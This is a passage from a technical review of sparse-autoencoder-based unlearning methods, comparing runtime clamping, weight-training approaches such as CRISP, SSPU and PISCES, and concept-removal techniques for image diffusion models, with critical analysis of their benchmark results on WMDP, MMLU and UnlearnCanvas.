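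The October version also adds a condition to a second theorem, which compares dynamic with static clamping. If no forget text has a share above zero but at or below the threshold, then dynamic clamping intervenes on as many forget texts as static clamping and on fewer retain texts. The theorem is true, but its condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. By the estimate above, about 6% of the WMDP questions escape the detector, so the condition would hold only if no selected feature fired in any of them. The theorem also counts a text as edited whether the method changes one token or all of them, so it doesn't show that dynamic clamping does less damage.

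### Detecting the subject or editing the features

Guardrails uses the same 20 features to detect the subject and to set the directions along which it pushes the model's activations. The benchmark results measure both uses together. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn more generally that when a method adds a gate and then beats static steering, the improvement may not come from better features.

Detection probably accounts for most of the gain over Farrell's clamp. Guardrails scored about 30 points lower on WMDP at a similar MMLU score, and its selection rule explains only a small part of that difference. The rest has to come from the detector and the very strong clamp on every token that it makes possible. Static clamping can't use such a strong clamp because it would also apply it to some harmless text.

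The clamp is so large that the direction in which it pushes the activation may not matter much. The feature directions have length 1, so setting 20 features to −500 moves the activation by about $500\sqrt{20}$, or 2,200, if the directions are roughly at right angles. RMU, in its best setting on the same model and layer, drives activations on hazardous text towards a random vector of length 400. Guardrails may therefore work much like RMU, by overwhelming the activation with a large meaningless vector, except that it uses an explicit detector to pick which texts to disrupt, whereas RMU has to learn this through fine-tuning.

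However, a clamp of −25 was almost as effective, and by the same calculation its push is only about 110. The choice of direction could well matter at that strength, since random directions matched the selected ones in only one of Farrell and colleagues' two models.

The Refusal Clamp result is consistent with the calculation. Khoriaty and colleagues used virus features only for detection and edited a feature unrelated to biology, yet got the lowest WMDP accuracy in their study. This shows that a good score doesn't require editing the biology features, although the comparison with Clamp Prime isn't controlled, since Refusal Clamp had twice as many features and a stronger clamp. Muhamed and colleagues also found that their detector could compensate for a looser selection of features, which suggests that the quality of individual features matters less once there is a detector.

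A detector needs only features that are strongly associated with the subject. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes this association from the effect of editing a feature and shows how the two can differ.

If detection accounts for most of a method's success, the natural comparison is a detector without an SAE. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, found that simple prompting and filtering gave unlearning results comparable to fine-tuning. They recommended that researchers compare more computationally intensive methods with such baselines. *ICCU* (2026) describes two filters of this kind that inspect only the incoming question. One uses a language model to check whether the question refers to anything on a list of forbidden topics, and the other uses a linear probe. When a filter flags a question,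 the system refuses to answer, and the model itself is unchanged.

The most important gap in the evidence is that none of the six methods Muhamed and colleagues compare with Guardrails on WMDP is a filter, even though Virginia Smith, a member of the team, also worked on the guardrail paper. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, a filter that caught 94% of the hazardous questions and refused to answer them would leave at most 6% correct. It would also give users a clear message, whereas a clamp of −500 may give them gibberish.

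Guardrails could still have practical advantages. It doesn't need a second language model, and because it takes its features from an existing SAE, it needs little or no labelled data to set up. A linear probe would take even less compute to run, but would need training on examples.

Four versions of the method, all with the same false-positive rate, would show where the benefit comes from:

| Detector | Treatment of flagged prompts | What the comparison isolates |
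|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Clamp the selected features | Guardrails as published |
| SAE features | Refuse to answer | Whether editing adds anything to detection |
| SAE features | Push equally far in random directions | Whether the selected directions matter |
| Linear probe at the same layer | Clamp the selected features | Whether SAE features are better detectors |

The test questions should include many about harmless biology, such as how vaccines work or why antibiotics fail. Editing is also most likely to prove useful on these questions. If a moderate clamp left the model able to explain vaccines but made it fail hazardous questions from the same flagged group, editing would achieve something that a filter cannot.

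## Training the suppression into the weights

A clamp is code that runs between two layers of the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep that code in place, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out and use the original model, including its knowledge of virology. This takes no skill and doesn't require an attack. Once the weights are public, only changing the weights themselves can help suppress that knowledge.

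Four methods from 2025 use an SAE to determine how to change the model's weights. Three train the model, one rewrites its weights directly, and none needs the SAE afterwards. Training could make these methods less sensitive to a badly chosen feature than clamping is, because a loss on the retain set can correct some of the harm the feature would do. Whether it does depends on where the procedure uses the features.

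### CRISP's three losses

CRISP picks its features at several layers with the count-and-ratio rule described earlier. It then fine-tunes the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $2{,}304 \times 2{,}304$ matrix, $B$ is $2{,}304 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 2{,}304$. With $r = 8$, there are about 37,000 numbers to train instead of 5.3 million. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$ and release a model of the same shape as before.

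Three losses guide the training. The unlearning loss is low when the selected features, $S$, are quiet on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\Big[\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} f_i(h_t) + \lambda\,c_t\Big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the average activation of all the features in the dictionary on token $t$. The retention loss is the squared distance between the new and original models' activations on the retain set, much as in RMU. The coherence loss is the same distance at the final layer, measured on 20 harmless sentences about subjects such as vaccines and the heart. It is meant to keep the model's prose readable on topics close to the forgotten subject. The total loss multiplies the unlearning loss by 0.01, the retention loss by 0.99 and the coherence loss by 0.01.

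Ashuach and colleagues train only layers 3 to 9, but they measure features as deep as layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 28 in Llama-3.1-8B. To suppress a feature beyond layer 9, the training has to change the earlier computation that leads to it. The best settings for biology suppress features at 6 layers in Gemma and 13 in Llama.

The loss can push a feature's activation down to zero but no further, and zeroing was too weak when Farrell and colleagues tried it at runtime. It may work here because CRISP covers many more layers, or because training removes what causes a feature to fire instead of subtracting its direction afterwards. Training may also leave part of the feature's signal in place. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, a feature whose score falls from 3 to 0.49 has an activation of zero, so there is no gradient to push the score lower.

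The term $\lambda c_t$ penalizes all features, whether or not they were selected. With 16,384 features, 30 of them selected, and $\lambda$ at 30 (the best value for Gemma), each selected feature gets about 19 times as much pressure as any other. But there are so many unselected features that $\lambda c_t$ outweighs the term for the selected ones whenever those supply less than about 5% of the total activation on a token. CRISP may therefore work partly by reducing all feature activations on virology text.

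A badly chosen feature affects the model through this loss, but training can compensate for some mistakes. Suppose CRISP selects a feature that serves both virology and ordinary biology. A clamp would change the feature wherever it fires, whereas CRISP penalises it only on the forget set. The retention loss keeps the model's activations close to their original values on biology abstracts, so the model can learn to suppress the feature on the forget set and keep it on those abstracts. This does not protect text that is in neither set, such as the news articles on which the "unfolding emergency" feature fires.

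Features that the selection missed get only the weak general pressure, and knowledge in the reconstruction error gets none. But CRISP never uses the decoder. Its loss depends on when features fire, so replacing every feature's direction $v_i$ with a random one would not change the training. The random decoder directions that worried Korznikov and colleagues are therefore a problem for clamping but not for CRISP, which needs a good encoder.

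### CRISP against RMU

Ashuach and colleagues presented CRISP in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They compared it with RMU and ELM. ELM trains the model to treat the unwanted subject as it would a harmless alternative. For each method, they tried 200 combinations of settings, chose the best one on half of the questions, and reported its results on the other half, so these scores are less inflated by luck than those of the runtime methods.

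| Model and subject | Method | Unwanted subject | Related subject | MMLU | Fluency (0–2) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | Unedited | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 | 56.60 |
| | RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 | 52.51 |
| | CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 | 60.10 |
| Gemma, biology | Unedited | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 | 54.37 |
| | RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 | 51.91 |
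| | CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 | 56.70 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | Unedited | 40.95 | 54.00 | 61.15 | 1.27 | 61.32 |
| | RMU | 33.70 | 55.00 | 61.15 | 0.68 | 52.47 |
| | CRISP | 29.38 | 53.00 | 58.86 | 1.14 | 61.74 |
| Gemma, cybersecurity | Unedited | 33.90 | 39.00 | 46.30 | 1.05 | 52.57 |
| | RMU | 28.67 | 36.00 | 44.79 | 0.64 | 44.79 |
| | CRISP | 27.26 | 38.00 | 46.26 | 0.81 | 49.02 |

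CRISP's best result is on biology in Llama. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 68.29% to 30.93%, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.81% to 74.13%. With RMU, accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed slightly higher, and accuracy on school and college biology fell over three times as much. The difference on the hazardous questions could be chance, because each score is based on about 637 questions, half of the WMDP biology set, and has a standard error of nearly two points. CRISP's advantage on school and college biology is more convincing because it is about six points in both models.

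In Gemma, RMU removed slightly more hazardous biology knowledge than CRISP did. The cybersecurity results are even closer, partly because the models had little cybersecurity knowledge to begin with. Gemma scored 33.90% before unlearning, less than nine points above guessing. The test of related knowledge covers school and college computer science. Every score on it is a whole number, so it probably has only about 100 questions, and the difference between 53% and 55% would be two answers.

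### What the overall score rewards

The last column is a harmonic mean of five numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{5}{\frac{1}{100-U} + \frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{50F} + \frac{1}{50C}}$$

$U$ is accuracy on the unwanted subject, $R$ on the related one and $M$ on MMLU. $F$ is fluency and $C$ is how well the text sticks to the concept in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 rated both from 0 to 2 on 100 short continuations. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest terms, so a method can't make up for one very poor result with several good ones.

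Fluency is usually the smallest term. For RMU on Llama biology, the five terms are 65, 68, 60, 28 (fluency) and 79. If RMU had matched CRISP's fluency with its other terms unchanged, its overall score would have been 58.5, and CRISP's lead would have shrunk from 7.6 points to 1.6. The harmonic mean of the three accuracy terms alone is 49.3 for the unedited model, 64.0 for RMU and 67.3 for CRISP, which seems a fairer comparison of how well the methods unlearn.

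The full score also produces strange rankings. It places the unedited model above RMU in all four comparisons, as if not unlearning were better, and the unedited Gemma above CRISP on cybersecurity. A model with no hazardous knowledge gains little from unlearning, so even a modest loss of fluency outweighs the gain.

Fluency matters because unlearning can garble even harmless text. When Llama continued a sentence about viral replication, it wrote a jumble of little words after RMU, "blah blah blah" after ELM, and readable text after CRISP. But CRISP's lead may come partly from its coherence loss, which trains on 20 sentences about health and biology written by Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 also rates the text in the fluency test, which covers similar subjects. RMU has no such loss, and the search for its best settings ignored fluency. ELM has a fluency loss and still did badly, so adding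 one doesn't guarantee readable text. Running RMU with CRISP's coherence loss would show how much of the lead comes from the SAE features.

On questions about Harry Potter, RMU scored higher overall than CRISP in Llama (58.02 against 53.81), but CRISP scored higher in Gemma (49.30 against 41.59).

### RMU with a subspace

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, keep RMU's basic approach and use the SAE to restrict it. Their method, SSPU, ranks features by squared activation, as Guardrails does. It collects the directions of the features most active on the forget set into one group and those of the least active into another. QR decomposition then turns each group into a set of perpendicular unit vectors, $U_{\text{rel}}$ for the relevant subspace and $U_{\text{irr}}$ for the irrelevant one.

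Before using RMU's random target vector $r$, SSPU projects it onto the irrelevant subspace and scales it to length $\gamma$:

$$c = \gamma\,\frac{U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top} r}{\|U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top} r\|}$$

It also adds a penalty on any change $\delta$ to the weights that falls outside the relevant subspace:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum \|(I - U_{\text{rel}}U_{\text{rel}}^{\top})\,\delta\|^2$$

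These weights take the model's activation as input, so the penalty encourages updates that change only their response to the relevant directions. The final term in the total loss is a retention loss on WikiText.

The test used gemma-2-2b-it, WMDP cybersecurity and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3:

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
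| Unedited | 37.59% | 56.83% | 49.20% | 43.75% |
| RMU | 27.13% | 56.00% | 47.12% | 39.80% |
| SSPU | 23.91% | 55.55% | 48.47% | 42.08% |

SSPU reached chance level and kept more mathematical ability than RMU. Wang and colleagues report a 2.88% gain in average utility, but the three scores in the table give a gain of 1.1 points, or 2.2%. RMU was already close to chance, where a model's tendency to favour one letter can move the score by a few points. They also reworded the questions as jailbreaks, and SSPU still scored 25% or lower.

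The relevant and irrelevant subspaces are less distinct than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues build the subspace from 1,024 features, while an activation in this model has 2,304 dimensions. If each subspace uses 1,024 features with independent directions, each spans 44% of those dimensions. The construction doesn't ensure that the irrelevant subspace is orthogonal to the relevant directions, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. For two random subspaces of this size, on average 44% of the squared length of a vector in one would lie in the other.

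The random target may not have much effect either. The published algorithm draws a new $r$ for every batch, so over many batches the targets cancel out and the forget loss mainly shrinks activations towards zero, whichever subspace the targets come from. This doesn't apply if the code draws $r$ only once.

Errors in feature selection affect SSPU through its subspaces. Including a harmless feature in the relevant subspace doesn't suppress it; it only gives the weights more freedom to change, and the retention loss limits the consequences. Missing a relevant feature makes useful changes harder. Neither mistake should matter much, because the forget loss replaces the whole activation, including any knowledge in the reconstruction error. But this also makes it harder to tell how much the features contribute to the result. There is no run with only one of the two subspaces, and *Auditing Post-Training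 Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the comparison with random subspaces in a different kind of model.

Zehavi and colleagues argue that SSPU's subspaces work for broad subjects that are well separated from the rest, but not for individual authors, whose activations overlap heavily with those of authors the model should remember. Because of this overlap, any subspace that contains the target also contains a lot of other information.

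### Editing the weights without training

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, dispense with training. Their method, PISCES, edits the model's MLP layers, the parts of each layer that earlier research associates with stored facts. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_j m_j(h)\,w_j$$

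The text determines the weights $m_j$, while the vectors $w_j$ are parameters of the model. PISCES passes these vectors through an SAE as if they were activations:

1. List words tied to the concept, such as "Greek" and "Athens", and use the logit lens to find features that promote or suppress them. Inspect the candidates by hand, and drop any whose removal badly lowers MMLU accuracy.
2. Encode every $w_j$, and keep the vectors on which a selected feature is strong compared with its maximum over all of them.
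3. In those vectors, set the feature to a large negative multiple of that maximum. (The sign flips if the neuron's weight $m_j$ is usually negative on text about the concept.)
4. Decode the result and write it back into the model in place of $w_j$.

The SAE was trained on the outputs of the whole layer, which are sums of vectors from thousands of neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reason that it should therefore also work on the individual vectors. However, because the encoder applies thresholds, its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs for the parts, and a single vector may be unlike anything in the SAE's training data. Decoding also writes the SAE's reconstruction error into the weights, so the method edits as few vectors as it can.

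They erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, with 100 settings per method and a separate validation set. Scores are percentages of the unedited model's accuracy:

| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
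| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |

PISCES was clearly better in Gemma, but in Llama the two were practically equal. They differed more after further fine-tuning on text about each concept that left out the answers to the test questions. In Llama, accuracy on the erased concept recovered to 65.4% of its original level with PISCES and to 93.2% with RMU. The edited models sometimes answered as if the question were about a related concept. When asked where the cup is on a golf course, the Gemma model answered that the ball goes into the pocket of a pool table.

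PISCES has no loss function to correct a bad feature after selection, so the error goes straight into the weights, just as it would go uncorrected into a clamp. The only safeguards are the manual inspection, the MMLU check and the search over settings, which can yield a gentler edit when a strong one does too much harm.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether better features led to better erasure. For each concept in Gemma, they recorded what share of the selected features represented the concept itself rather than something broader or different. Accuracy after erasure tended to be lower when that share was higher (correlation −0.72, p = 0.01).

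That correlation depends on two concepts, uranium and pornography. None of their features matched the concept (those for uranium were about nuclear matters in general), and the model kept 37% of its accuracy on uranium and 40% on pornography. The correlation across the other nine concepts is +0.26, so the data support only the conclusion that erasure works poorly when the SAE has no feature for a concept. Among concepts with mostly suitable features, the quality of the match explains little. All the features for Greek culture matched, and the model kept 27% of its accuracy, while only half of those for ancient Rome matched, and it kept 3%.

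### Making a known person unknown

In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) build on earlier evidence that some features fire on names familiar to the model and others on unfamiliar names. To make a model forget Stephen King, they train it to process his name as it would an unfamiliar one.

They run famous names and invented ones through the model and record how often each feature fires on the last token of a name. A feature counts as "known" if its rate on famous names is more than 40 percentage points higher than on invented ones, and as "unknown" if it is more than 40 points lower. Training then minimises

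$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in \text{known}} \max(z_i + 1,\,0) + \sum_{i \in \text{unknown}} \max(1 - z_i,\,0)$$

where $z_i$ is feature $i$'s score before $\sigma$, on the last token of the target's name. The loss reaches zero when every known feature has a score of −1 or lower and every unknown feature has a score of 1 or higher. Unlike CRISP's loss, it keeps pushing after a feature has stopped firing, and it has a definite end point. Each step works on one randomly chosen layer, because training on all the layers at once was unstable.

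Yamashita and colleagues check the model every ten epochs and keep the last version whose score on other knowledge has fallen by no more than 10%. They use this check in place of a retention loss, and they applied it to the other methods they compared. Across 100 real people, correct answers about the target fell from 81.1% to 46.8% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 80.1% to 57.1% in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Scores on other knowledge fell by 0.4 and 1.5 points, respectively.

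With the best competing methods, Llama got 56.9% right (RMU) and Gemma 71.6% (gradient ascent). Both methods trained only on the last token of the name. When RMU trained on whole passages about the person, Llama got 79.2% right, so much of the improvement in that model comes from concentrating on the name. The features account for at most the last ten points. In Gemma, concentrating on the name did not improve RMU, and the features, or the loss built on them, seem to matter more.

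None of these features is about Stephen King. A "known" feature fires on most famous people, so it is highly entangled, and clamping it would presumably affect the model's knowledge of all of them. Yamashita and colleagues still got a fairly selective result, because the loss applies only to the target's name and training can change the weights in a way that affects little else. This is the best evidence in the four papers that training can make up for entangled features.

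Training can't correct for features that represent something other than what they were selected for. The invented names come from TOFU, whose fictitious authors may differ from celebrities in more than fame, for instance in how common their names are in ordinary text. A feature for rare surnames could then be mistaken for an "unknown" feature. Training would give Stephen King the signature of a rare surname, and the loss would still fall as expected.

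### The missing comparison of SAEs

None of the four papers compared SAEs of different quality on the same model and target. Ashuach and colleagues and Yamashita and colleagues each used two SAE collections, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, but on different models, so any effect of the SAE can't be separated from the effect of the model. The SSPU experiments trained with a single SAE. Wang and colleagues tried six layers, but only by steering features at runtime. They chose the layer where accuracy on hazardous questions fell most and didn't report the side effects at each layer.

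Both Ashuach and colleagues and Wang and colleagues list the need for a well-trained SAE as a limitation, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that PISCES can erase only concepts that the SAE has captured. But the only measurement of how these methods' results change with feature quality is the correlation across PISCES's eleven concepts, which compares features within one collection.

The experiment would be easy to run on CRISP because Gemma Scope includes SAEs of several sizes and sparsity levels for the same layers of Gemma-2-2B. One could repeat the biology test with each SAE, retuning the settings each time, and add an SAE with random encoder weights as a lower limit. If the random encoder did nearly as well, the retention loss and the general pressure on all features would probably explain CRISP's results. If accuracy on related biology fell steadily as the SAEs got worse, the features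 would explain the results, and anyone using CRISP would have good reason to choose the SAE carefully.

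## Removing concepts from image generators

Two groups have each compared SAEs of different quality on the same image generator and unlearning targets, a comparison that is missing for language models. They changed how they trained the SAE to get cleaner features, then measured how much unlearning improved.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, often 50 or 100, guided by a written prompt. Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an open model. At every step, its network holds a grid of activations in which each position corresponds to a patch of the image. The relevant layers are cross-attention blocks, where the patches take in information from the words of the prompt, and the grid there is 16 by 16. An SAE can process each patch at each step as it would process a token, so an image made in 100 steps yields 25,600 activations.

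The usual test is UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 artistic styles that comes with a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on them. After someone removes dogs, for example, the model draws images from prompts such as "An image of Dogs in Cartoon style", and image classifiers try to name the object and the style. There are three scores:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of dog prompts whose images the classifier no longer recognises as dogs.
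- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of images of other objects that it still recognises.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of images whose style it still recognises.

Papers usually report the average of the three scores. An unedited model would score about 0, 100 and 100, for an average of 67, so an average of 80 is a gain of only about 13 points. Two older methods without SAEs, ESD and UCE, average 64 and 56 on objects, which is lower than the unedited model. The first score also counts any image that the classifier fails to identify as a success, so a grey smear scores as well as a good picture that leaves out the removed object.

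### SAeUron's score and multiplier

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each with 20,480 features, of which 32 are active on a patch. To find the features for a concept $c$, they compare each feature's share of the total activation on images with and without it, separately for every denoising step $t$:

$$s_i(t,c) = \frac{\bar f_i(t,c)}{\sum_j \bar f_j(t,c)} - \frac{\bar f_i(t,\neg c)}{\sum_j \bar f_j(t,\neg c)}$$

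Here $\bar f_i(t,c)$ is the feature's average activation on images that contain the concept, and $\bar f_i(t,\neg c)$ is its average on the others. A feature that accounts for 2% of all activation on dog images and 0.1% on the rest has a score of 0.019. Dividing by the totals keeps features that fire strongly on all images from dominating the list.

The method then changes each selected feature wherever it fires above its overall average:

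$$f_i' = \gamma_c\,\bar f_i(t,c)\,f_i$$

The multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative. If a dog feature has an activation of 4 on some patch, an average of 2 on dog images and a multiplier of −5, its new activation is 4 × 2 × −5 = −40. Multiplying by the average amplifies differences in scale between features, although Cywiński and Deja describe it as a normalisation. If the feature fired twice as strongly throughout, its new activation would be −160, four times as far from zero. Multipliers are therefore hard to compare between SAEs, because the same value can produce a small edit in one and a large edit in another.

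SAeUron averaged 97.85% on styles, the best of the ten methods compared, but only 83.69% on objects. Cywiński and Deja don't explain the gap directly, but their other experiments suggest a reason. Disabling the block they had chosen for styles removed the style almost entirely, while disabling the one for objects left the objects badly degraded but still visible. Some of the information about objects must therefore come from other blocks, so editing a single block can't remove all of it.

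Styles were also easier to edit. One feature and a multiplier of −1 were enough for every style. Objects needed about two features on average and multipliers between −1 and −30, which Cywiński and Deja had to tune for each object. The stronger edits did more damage. The classifier recognised the style in only 76.78% of images after they removed an object, but recognised the object in 98.10% after they removed a style.

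### One feature per concept

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, blame the difficulty with objects on concepts that the SAE has split among several features. They start from an ordinary SAE, assign each object and style to the feature with the highest SAeUron score, and continue training with an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{assign}} = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(v_{c})$$

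where $v_c$ is the assigned feature's score before the TopK step, on a patch from an image of concept $c$. The loss is 0.69 when that score is 0 and 0.05 when it is 3, so training pushes the dog feature to fire on dog images. Another term discourages object features from firing in step with style features, and a third keeps activations sparse.

This concentrated the concepts as intended. For flowers, the highest score of any feature rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Unlearning now changes one feature per concept, so only the multiplier needs tuning, which takes 7 trials instead of 210. On objects, SAEmnesia averaged 91.51%, compared with 82.29% for SAeUron. When Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects one after another, SAEmnesia's unlearning accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. However, the average of the two retain scores had by then fallen to 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for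 SAeUron, so both models had lost much of what they should have kept.

The 9.22 points depend heavily on the baseline. Three papers report quite different object scores for SAeUron:

| Source of the SAeUron scores | Unlearning | Other objects | Styles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% | 83.69% |
| *SAEmnesia* | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |
| Kim and colleagues | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% | 89.96% |

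The last row comes from *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026). They retrained SAeUron themselves and got almost the same average, 89.41%. Against their figures, SAEmnesia's average would be only about 1.6 points higher. SAEmnesia would still remove far more, but it would also do more damage to styles. At least part of the reported improvement may therefore come from how each team set up the baseline.

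It is also unclear whether less overlap between concepts caused the gain. In SAeUron, the same feature was the most active one for both cats and dogs at ten denoising steps, and this was also true at ten steps in the final version of SAEmnesia. A variant with a different loss eliminated this overlap but averaged only 79.9%, lower than SAeUron. The assignment loss may have helped mainly by strengthening the chosen feature's link to its concept, since it does not directly stop the dog feature from firing on cats or other features from representing dogs.

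Changing one feature was not always enough to remove a concept. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model. It found 18 with SAeUron, which changed 205 features, and 47 with SAEmnesia, which changed one. Changing two features reduced SAEmnesia's count to 9. Cassano and colleagues suggest that nudity was too rare in the SAE's training data for the concept to be concentrated in a single feature.

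### Separating concepts with a contrastive loss

SAEParate, the method of Kim and colleagues, lets a concept use several features but trains different concepts to have different patterns of activation. For each training image, it averages the feature scores over all patches, giving more weight to patches that attend to the concept's name in the prompt. It then scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector $u$. A contrastive loss makes these vectors similar for images of the same concept and dissimilar for images of different ones:

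$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp(u\cdot u^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

Here $u^{+}$ comes from another image of the same concept, the sum covers all other images in the batch, and $\tau$ is 0.07. The full loss averages this over all such pairs. Suppose the first image shows a dog, and the rest of the batch is another dog image, with a similarity of 0.9, and a cat image. If the cat's similarity is 0.85, the loss is 0.40. If it is 0.1, the loss is practically zero, so training strongly pushes cats away from dogs.

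SAEmnesia labels every patch of a dog image as dog, including the grass. When Kim and colleagues weighted all patches equally in a smaller version of their experiment, unlearning accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 95.6% when they weighted patches by attention.

On objects, SAEParate averaged 95.12%. Its lead over other methods was largest when the model had to remove a combination, such as dogs in cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and cartoons of other things. On this test it averaged 94.52%, compared with 56.93% for SAeUron. SAeUron did no better when Kim and colleagues trained it for as many passes over the data as SAEParate, so longer training doesn't explain the results.

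SAEParate also adds a layer to the encoder, so Kim and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using an eighth of the usual training prompts. They also tried the Matryoshka design. For each SAE they measured how similar the average feature activations of different concepts were, with lower values meaning better separation:

| SAE | Similarity between concepts | Unlearning accuracy | Average of three scores |
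|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 | 58.1% | 84.1% |
| Extra encoder layer only | 0.64 | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.71 | 83.8% | 90.2% |
| Matryoshka | 0.30 | 81.2% | 89.3% |
| SAEParate | 0.06 | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| SAEParate with Matryoshka | 0.02 | 93.1% | 95.0% |

This is the most direct evidence available that SAEs with cleaner features are better for unlearning. The two SAEs with almost no similarity between concepts had the best results, with the image model, targets and editing method held constant. But the relationship is loose. The contrastive loss alone raised unlearning accuracy by 26 points while barely changing the similarity, and the extra layer alone reduced the similarity but made unlearning worse. When the first four SAEs are ranked from lowest to highest similarity, the contrastive one comes third, though it has the best unlearning results of the four.

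In these experiments, nearly all of the improvement was in removal, while retention was already above 96% with the ordinary SAE. This is unexpected because if an SAE represents dogs and cats with the same feature, suppressing dogs should harm cats, so separating them should mainly improve retention. Tuning may explain the result. When concepts share features, strong edits harm other concepts, so the best compromise is an edit too weak to remove the target. Separating the features would allow a stronger edit with less of this harm.

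A test in which Kim and colleagues removed five objects in sequence supports this. With SAeUron, unlearning accuracy ended between 97% and 100% for every object, but the average of the two retain scores fell to 5% because the model could barely draw anything. SAEParate kept that average at 88%, though it removed two of the objects only about 70% of the time.

SAEParate achieved these results despite worse reconstruction. The share of unexplained variance rose from 17.2% to 21.7%. Selecting an SAE by reconstruction score would therefore have led to the one that was much worse at unlearning, which fits the doubts about such scores in language models.

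### Activations outside the normal range

Better features don't prevent damage from the edit itself. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on SAEmnesia, conclude that SAE features are good at locating a concept but poor at removing it. They examined four kinds of SAE: SAeUron's, SAEmnesia's, a supervised design called G-SAE that they adapted from language models, and one for SDXL-Turbo, a newer model that can generate an image in a single step.

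For each object, they generated an image, recorded the activations of every patch where the SAE detected the object, and did the same after the edit. They then measured how many of the edited values lay outside the original distribution, and how many activation vectors had a length outside the original range. These are the results for a multiplier of median strength, along with the share of images that contained visible artifacts such as grey blobs:

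| SAE | Values out of range | Lengths out of range | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without any edit, 1 to 2% of images had artifacts. The lengths of the original vectors clustered around 100, while some edited vectors reached lengths of 1,000.

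SAEmnesia needs much smaller multipliers than SAeUron (−6.6 on average, compared with −21.25), but the two push activations out of range about equally often. A smaller multiplier therefore doesn't necessarily mean a gentler edit. This pattern would be expected from the multiplier formula if SAEmnesia's supervised features fire more strongly.

Poor reconstruction can't be the main reason the edited vectors fall out of range. The edits for G-SAE and SDXL-Turbo add a direction to the original activation, which preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, yet they moved nearly every vector out of the normal range of lengths. It is less clear that being out of range causes the artifacts. G-SAE had the fewest artifacts of the four SAEs even though 99.5% of its vectors had an abnormal length. The share of out-of-range values matches the artifact rates better than the share of abnormal lengths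 does, but four SAEs are too few to settle the question.

### Replacing the patches

If features can locate a horse in an image, the method doesn't have to edit those features to remove it. Cassano and colleagues use the SAE only as a detector:

1. At each denoising step, mark every patch where at least one of the horse features fires above its average.
2. Mark the neighbouring patches as well, since information about the horse tends to spread into them.
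3. Replace the activation of each marked patch with that of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same image and the same step.

The method replaces activations with others that the model has just produced, without using the decoder or tuning a multiplier. Each replacement is therefore normal on its own, although a patch of sky may end up in the middle of a field.

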